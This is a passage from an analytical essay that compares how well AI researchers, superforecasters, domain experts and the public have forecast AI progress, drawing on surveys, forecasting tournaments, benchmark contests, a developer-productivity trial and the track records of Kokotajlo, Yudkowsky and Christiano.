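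His other changes had a larger effect. He combined the answers on tasks and occupations, weighting them equally, and took the median probability for each year, where Grace and colleagues had taken the mean. His pooled curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The move in the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 is twice as large as the well-known shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it comes entirely from his analysis of the same answers. The shift between surveys is more reliable, because Grace and colleagues used the same method for both.

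Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is more confident about combining the two questions, and gives a practical reason. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date (2047), one also gave the later date (2116), and none gave only the later date. Readers of the other literature on AI risk have therefore mostly seen the earlier date without the later one.

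He is right that this is misleading, but 2073 lies between two contradictory sets of answers and describes neither. A reader who sees both dates can at least tell that the answers conflict.

Adamczewski's most useful change is probably to show how much the researchers disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave full automation a chance between 1% and 60%, and a quarter gave it less than 1%. In answers to the occupations question alone, forecasts for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty. He concedes that some of this spread comes from the wording, and that a purist might call expert opinion on the question undefined.

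### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Grace and colleagues write that researchers' familiarity with AI and its past progress puts them in a good position to make educated guesses. But they add that these researchers "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect progress. They also treat the framing effects as evidence that even the pooled answers are not an accurate guide.

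A researcher can know a great deal about why a network fails to learn without ever having had to use that knowledge to forecast when AI will reach a milestone. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, whereas some outsiders have spent years on the question.

Grace and colleagues also asked a question closer to what researchers see at work: how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This method probably makes better use of researchers' knowledge than asking for a date directly, but it assumes a steady pace, and 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers.

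Practitioners' incoherent answers don't prove that they forecast worse than other people. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk varied nearly a millionfold with the wording. Tetlock's nuclear experts weren't reliably coherent either, but they beat the generalists. The framing effects do limit how precisely anyone can say what practitioners believe. A philosopher who expects HLMI in 2070 disagrees with the 2047 figure, but her date is well within the range that practitioners gave when Grace and colleagues changed the question.

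### Which milestones have machines reached?

Besides HLMI and full automation, the survey covers 39 narrower tasks. Each respondent estimated when four of them would become feasible, which produced about 250 forecasts per task. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. According to the pooled forecasts from 2023, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

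Writing simple Python code is one of the clearer cases of AI progressing faster than researchers forecast. In the 2022 survey, their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that the task would be feasible by about 2027. In the 2023 survey, that date was about 2025. But ChatGPT could already write short Python programs when OpenAI released it in November 2022. The surveys counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could get AI to do it in less than a year, so this one was almost certainly feasible when researchers answered the 2022 survey that summer.

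A strict reader could object to that verdict because the milestone describes a system that receives only a specification and some examples, such as lists before and after sorting, and ChatGPT had seen countless sorting programs in its training data. But AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, wrote programs for unseen contest problems from a description and a few examples, and did about as well as an average human entrant. On either reading, the researchers predicted the milestone several years too late, though many of them could have tried the task for themselves. If the true date was 2022, they had given less than 50% to an event that happened, so they scored worse than someone who always says 50%.

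Other milestones are harder to judge. One was a new song that listeners couldn't distinguish from the work of a particular star. In April 2023, six months before that year's survey, a track with AI-generated imitations of Drake's and the Weeknd's voices drew a huge audience online. A person had written the song, so whether it counts depends on whether AI had to do the writing too. The 2023 respondents also gave at least an even chance that an AI system would build a payment-processing site from scratch by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model unaided. Programming agents can now do much of both jobs, but whether they have met the first milestone may depend on whether a working demonstration is enough or the site must be one that a bank would trust.

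Respondents also seem to have misjudged the order of some milestones. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since proved new results. Apparently no machine-written novel has become a best-seller. The novel might still count as feasible, since a laboratory might be able to produce one but not bother, but a 20-year lead for fiction looks badly wrong.

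These errors are all in the same direction, but they count as one failure rather than several because they share a cause. Large language models improved faster than most researchers expected, which affected programming, songs and mathematics together. That improvement is weaker evidence about tasks such as wiring a house, which HLMI also includes.

Researchers' forecasts had not always tended to be too late, either. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and the newer rounds gave later dates for 15 of them. The later respondents evidently thought the 2016 forecasts had been too early for most of these tasks. On Python, at least, the 2022 forecast was too late.

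### Who answers, and who was there to ask

Response rates to AI Impacts' surveys have fallen, from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations in 2024, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey.

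In principle, the missing answers could greatly change a survey's result. Suppose 15% of the people invited reply, and half of them expect HLMI within 20 years. The share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the others agree, to 92.5%, if all of them do. Only evidence about the people who did not reply can narrow that range.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), in which Grace answers critics of the survey's methods, provides some evidence about whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress and offered payment, typically $50, so people had little chance to select themselves by opinion. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of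 extinction or something similar, the same as the whole sample. That match is hard to explain if the results came from an excess of worried volunteers.

That last check concerns risk, though, and some people may still have declined for reasons related to their timelines. The best evidence on dates suggests that the survey's forecasts are slightly later than they would have been if everyone had replied. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI sooner. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only a tenth of those invited.

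The 2024 sample probably includes few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues Grace draws on. Those staff see new systems first, though they also have commercial reasons to sound confident. The survey is therefore a better guide to the opinions of academic researchers than to those of the people building the largest models.

A survey of conference authors would leave out everyone who chose another career, even if every author responded. If people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to make a career of it, the conference authors as a group could have been too optimistic before they learned anything about neural networks. Selection can also have the opposite effect if people who expect AI soon are frightened by it and go into policy, or join a company that doesn't publish.

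Comparing practitioners with outsiders can't separate these effects from the effects of knowledge. A fairer test would record students' forecasts before they chose a subject and again after some of them had trained in deep learning. If only the trained students' forecasts changed, training would be the likelier cause, and later events could show whether it had made those forecasts more accurate.

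## Who did better when AI forecasts were scored side by side?

The nearest available test is a contest in which people with different backgrounds forecast the same AI results. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned one in August 2021. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. His own research group had released one of them, MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and the contest used a version of CIFAR-10 that tests whether it can classify small pictures altered to fool it.

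The forecasters came from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 took part, for an average of about $20 per question.

| Benchmark | Crowd's central forecast for June 2022 | Best actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

On MATH and MMLU, the true score fell outside the range that the crowd had given a 90% chance of containing it. Yet Steinhardt had thought these forecasters optimistic. The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%, and he was surprised by their forecast that a system would pass 50% by 2025, which happened three years early.

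Steinhardt concluded that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He may be right, but he had no forecasts from such researchers to score. He relied on his own surprise, his sense that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and at least one person's remark that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond existing systems.

The size of the error on MATH also depended heavily on the deadline. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training in mathematics, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the question closed. If Google had announced it a day later, the crowd's forecast would have been almost 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

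Other generalists did no better. Eli Lifland published his own forecast for MATH, and the result fell even further outside his range than outside the crowd's. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed the score Minerva reached in 2022.

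### A practitioner enters his own contest

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. This time the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both well within his range. He had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was far outside their range, even though they had an extra month and could have read Steinhardt's reasoning.

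Steinhardt's reasoning shows how technical knowledge can help. Hypermind's central forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, but he pointed out that combining the mathematical training of one existing model, Minerva, with the more efficient training recipe of another, DeepMind's Chinchilla, should already give about 74%. For MATH, he listed likely improvements and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that newer models would also train on more data.

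This evidence comes from one practitioner on two questions, and he scored a contest that he had entered. Metaculus, which requires no credentials, did as well as he did. But a machine-learning researcher's careful written forecasts were much more accurate than he had expected from his informal impressions of the field. He attributed some of the difference to effort and some to selection, since researchers who volunteer forecasts may be better at making them.

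Some people also had private information that skill could not replace. One forecaster in Hypermind's contest later said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. Practitioners are probably more likely to have such information, but a policy adviser who tests unreleased models could have it too.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), was designed to compare experts with generalists. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics or existential risk in general.

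*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and finally in mixed teams. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy, persuasive arguments and predicting what other participants would say. Everyone stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

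Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's minds about long-run threats, even after four months of discussion. On the MATH benchmark, however, the superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that the best score in 2024 would be above 55%, then later raised their forecasts. Many had apparently given their first answers before Minerva came out or without having heard of it. The two groups' final forecasts were therefore not independent, and this may have hidden some of the experts' initial advantage.

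By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. It now counts 172 questions in all, presumably because it treats each date as a separate question. The table gives the probabilities for four AI outcomes from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.

| What happened | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
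|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, and on average assigned about two and a half times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. But neither group did well. As a rough illustration, if we treat each figure as a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' average Brier score would be 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, while saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

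The four results all stem from the rapid improvement of language models, as do the milestones that AI researchers misjudged in their surveys. The four results are therefore closer to one success for the experts than to four.

### Why were the groups level overall?

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Worse results on other questions must therefore have offset the experts' lead on AI progress.

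Climate technology is one area where the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

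In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something about language models that the superforecasters missed. Or people may tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and in 2022 AI happened to be about to advance quickly. Two fields are too few to choose between these explanations, though the superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH suggest that knowledge played some part, including knowledge of a recent result that anyone could have looked up.

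Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. That would put them in about the bottom 3% of participants. As in Tetlock's earlier research, some knowledge or skill clearly helped, but people who had plenty of either got similar scores.

Individual forecasters in both groups were nevertheless less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

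The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. The domain experts thought AI much more dangerous than the superforecasters did, so a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and risk estimates would have favoured one group. But all the correlations were close to zero, meaning that people who did well on the 38 questions were about as worried about extinction as people who did badly.

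That result doesn't show that both sides are equally likely to be right about extinction. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone could predict next year's hydrogen prices well without any insight into whether people will be able to control machines more capable than themselves.

### Who were the AI experts?

The XPT would be strong evidence for the value of deep-learning experience if its AI experts were deep-learning researchers. The organisers had two analysts sort applicants into fields by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements, according to a passage of the full report that a reader quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This procedure can identify people who have worked on AI, but it might count a paper on AI policy as much as one on training methods.

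Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes the superforecaster Peter McCluskey's account of taking part. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, who seemed to have qualified by publishing something respectable on one of the tournament's subjects. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, so other teams may have included several deep-learning researchers. He was also more worried about AI than most superforecasters, and frustrated that he couldn't persuade them.

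The experts were unusual in other ways. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. These figures cover experts in every field, but they suggest that many of the AI experts came to the subject through concern about its risks. Experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who agreed to spend months debating human extinction with strangers were probably more open to strange ideas than their colleagues.

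Many of the AI experts may therefore have been outsiders who worked on AI safety or policy. If so, the table above mostly compares outsiders who followed AI closely with outsiders who did not. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Someone could learn why that was wrong by reading about recent models for a few weeks, without training one. The XPT provides some evidence that such reading helps, but hardly any about how much a deep-learning career adds.

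### A panel with more practitioners

The institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), recruited more people who build AI systems. It began in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. Its experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. At most 45% of the experts are likely to be practitioners, even counting all the computer scientists and industry staff, and some of those may not work on deep learning. Twenty of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

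The experts' forecasts hardly differ by profession, so their overall median is a reasonable guide to what the computer scientists think. That median has already been far off on at least one result. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published these forecasts.

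A reader's comment on that post makes the miss look a little less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so 14% was about two problems and 33% was five. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved two more than that total. That is still a large gain in a few weeks, but with so few problems, a little luck could change a score by several years' worth of forecast progress.

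AI also seems to have progressed faster than most of the panel expected on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Only 23% of LEAP's experts, and 6% of the public, expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030, meaning that a system could solve a typical problem that might take a doctoral student several days. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the problem set since the panel answered, so the institute will have to decide how to score the question. But the experts who expected saturation by 2030 look right, and the experts as a group were at least closer than the public.

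The panel's spring 2026 survey allows a better comparison. Respondents forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure published by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's median forecasts.

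| Group | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year with an even chance of reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3.0 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The public's median forecast for the end of the year was already too low, and the experts' and superforecasters' medians were above METR's figure by no more than half an hour, with more than seven months left. Anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen the result, so these medians may be slightly more accurate than they would have been without it.

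The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts in the XPT, but here they expected faster progress. They had also moved further on a broader question. LEAP asks how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts had started. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Nobody can score the question until 2040, so it is too early to say that the superforecasters were catching up with people who had understood AI sooner. They may also just be quicker to change their minds.

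Some of the forecasts will never show clearly who understands AI better, because their outcomes depend on people's opinions. One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each best matched reality. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. A panelist could do well by predicting their colleagues' opinions, even if those colleagues turn out to be poor judges of AI. The XPT has a similar question about whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Its experts gave this a 9% chance and its superforecasters 1%.

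### Predicting benchmarks and predicting sales

At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to general readers, ran a survey that tested forecasts of AI benchmarks and wider effects. Most of the 421 respondents had found it through the site's newsletter or social media. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, and Peter Wildeford, who came 14th, are better known for forecasting AI than for building it.

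| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

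The respondents did fairly well on benchmarks, with Cybench as the main exception, but much worse on revenue. They could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, but on revenue only 58% did.

Part of the revenue error came from an old starting figure. The survey listed the companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year, but the figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, which was still too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents mostly expected very fast progress, and half thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030, but they still underestimated how much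 customers would spend.

They had mixed success predicting OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three went up, which gives those forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give a novice useful help with such weapons. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and even biology experts had made a similar mistake in an earlier study.

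Epoch AI found no significant difference in how well respondents forecast the benchmarks between those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. As it points out, someone can expect scores to rise quickly but still think HLMI is far off because they doubt that high scores mean much. A philosopher who expects HLMI late could therefore forecast next year's benchmarks as well as an engineer who expects it early. However, Epoch AI did not compare respondents who worked in AI with those who did not.

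### A trial that surprised both professions

METR ran a trial in 2025 for which economists and machine-learning experts made separate forecasts. Becker, Rush and colleagues describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they already knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each task, then compared how long tasks took when they were allowed and when they weren't.

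| Who made the estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, before the results | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, before the results | 38% less |
| The programmers, before starting | 24% less |
| The programmers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The economists and the machine-learning experts both predicted the wrong direction and missed by nearly 60 percentage points. The measurement was imprecise because the study had only 16 programmers, and the researchers thought the true effect could be anything from a 2% to a 39% increase. Both groups' forecasts were far outside that range.

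The machine-learning experts presumably knew more than the economists about what the tools could do. But the result also depended on how much time people would spend writing instructions, waiting for answers and correcting code that didn't suit a large, mature project. The programmers knew those projects best and made the least inaccurate forecast, but even they didn't notice that the tools had slowed them down. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's condition of clear feedback wasn't met, because nobody can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI.

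This was only one trial, and the tools soon improved. METR started a second experiment later in 2025, but reported in February 2026 that its results were hard to interpret because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Some stayed out or held back the tasks where AI would help most, which made the tools look less useful than they were. AI appeared to cut the time per task by 18% among programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% among new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero, though METR thought the real saving was probably larger. The two professions may have been right that AI would save time but expected this too soon, though a saving of 18% would still be less than half of what either had predicted.

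## What do the records of prominent individuals show?

Several well-known outsiders and practitioners have made public forecasts about AI that anyone can now check. Checking them matters because readers can't tell from group scores how far to trust a particular person.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, before he joined OpenAI. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

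Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him.

| Year in the story | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are "fun to talk to but erratic" | OpenAI released ChatGPT that November |
| 2023 | Revenue is high enough to "recoup training costs within a year or so" | OpenAI ended the year earning about $2 billion a year, and training a leading model cost upwards of $100 million |
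| 2024 | "Lots of new fabs" (chip factories) ease the chip shortage | Nearly all the new factories were late, and the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | America and China are in a "full-on chip battle" | The US restricted chip exports two years earlier, in 2022 |
| 2025 | Running models for longer before they answer matters more than making them bigger | Leading companies had adopted this approach by then |
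| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | A system called Cicero did well in 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing a machine |
| 2026 | The internet has split into political territories, each with its own AI propaganda and censorship | This did not happen |

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who later wrote a scenario with Kokotajlo, says of him, "He got it all right," and then lists exceptions. This was generous, because Kokotajlo's story also mentions "Harris' election" in 2024, which Kamala Harris lost.

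Jonny Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. He marked 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (His summary gives 8 and 6, but his figures for each year add up to 9 and 7.) Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were right, compared with seven of the sixteen about 2024. He thought the technical claims were generally more accurate than those about society.

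Spicer spent about an hour grading the claims, relying mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after talking to Eli Lifland, who was also working with Kokotajlo. One of the claims he thought most impressive was that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As evidence, he first cited a model that used less than a tenth of that, then replaced it when a reader pointed him to one that used 3 × 10²⁵. The grades are a useful rough guide, but another person could easily have put several claims in different columns.

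Even so, the essay is impressive. It described a sequence from text predictors to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves, then to assistants that act on a user's behalf. Few people were predicting this in 2021. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned about the obvious next step at each stage and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

His second scenario, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025, with Lifland and Alexander among his co-authors. In it, AI takes over programming in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. He and his co-authors graded its 2025 forecasts themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that, overall, the measures they tracked had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

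That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical forecasts were about computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. The mean of all 15 is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The headline result is less favorable because it was averaged by category to keep computing power from dominating.

The individual results were mixed. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, whereas most respondents to AI Digest's survey had badly underestimated revenue. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than forecast.

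Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times the pace implied by the authors' model, but 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is fairer, since readers in April 2025 saw only the graph. The authors also scored badly on how much AI speeds up AI research, mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. One of them had to explain this to the newsletter Second Thoughts, which had interpreted the score differently.

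If progress continues at 0.65 of the pace *AI 2027* forecast, the transition it placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Its authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By their own grading, the forecast was too early, though not by much so far.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought many people were accepting this because of who had said it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate was a low-to-middle single-digit percentage.

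Yudkowsky made two early forecasts that were clearly wrong. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's third example is harder to score. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers using deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that could rewrite itself and soon transform the world. One of his reasons was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind might be fairly simple. Garfinkel replies that a short program might still need enormous computing power to learn anything. Hanson had put more emphasis on computing power and data, and progress since then has fit his view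 better. But he had also praised Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to write common sense by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning advanced faster than his position in the debate implied.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He defended the selection by arguing that Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. Garfinkel later admitted that he hadn't properly supported his main claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He said he had picked the examples that came to mind and might now drop one about a technical argument for AI risk. But he still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident forecasts. He rejected a comparison between Yudkowsky's early forecast and a silly school essay, saying that few 20-year-olds decide a new technology will soon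 kill everyone and then found an organisation to prevent it.

The longest reply came from Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that cautious researchers have cleaner records partly because they have made fewer big claims. Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and still take Yudkowsky's general view very seriously.

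He gave an example. Suppose the value of an organisation that supports Yudkowsky's research depends on a few of his claims being right. Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then gives it 30% of the weight, gets:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

The organisation then looks about twice as valuable as it would to someone who ignored Yudkowsky. Ngo thought a factor of two rarely changes a funding decision in such an uncertain field.

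Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, answered that the probabilities can matter far more than that. He guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99%. If so, preventing human extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. At a 50% chance, it matters in half of them. A funder who adopted Yudkowsky's figure outright would value that work 5,000 times less than one who used 50%.

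Garfinkel's reply to Ngo seems right to me. He separated whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. The first person to take an idea seriously may have seen something that others missed, or may have needed less evidence than others to be convinced. Yudkowsky's early work on AI risk is therefore a good reason to read his arguments, but a much weaker reason to believe a forecast of 99% over one of 5%.

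### The Olympiad disagreement

Yudkowsky also did better than a practitioner on one recorded forecast. In November 2021 he and Paul Christiano, who had worked on language models at OpenAI, discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or higher. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his as 8%.

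In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a higher probability than Christiano or either group in the XPT had, but he still thought it unlikely. His Brier score would be 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better), and both would have done better by saying 50%.

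Christiano had said in advance how much credit this should earn. Yudkowsky had given twice as much probability to what happened, and a factor of two is one bit of information:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Taken literally, the one bit Yudkowsky earned means doubling his weight relative to Christiano's. A reader objected that this was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and Christiano agreed that a very small update would be reasonable. He had been testing his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. Another commenter thought that most deep-learning researchers would have given a probability above 16%, so the result hardly favored outsiders in general.

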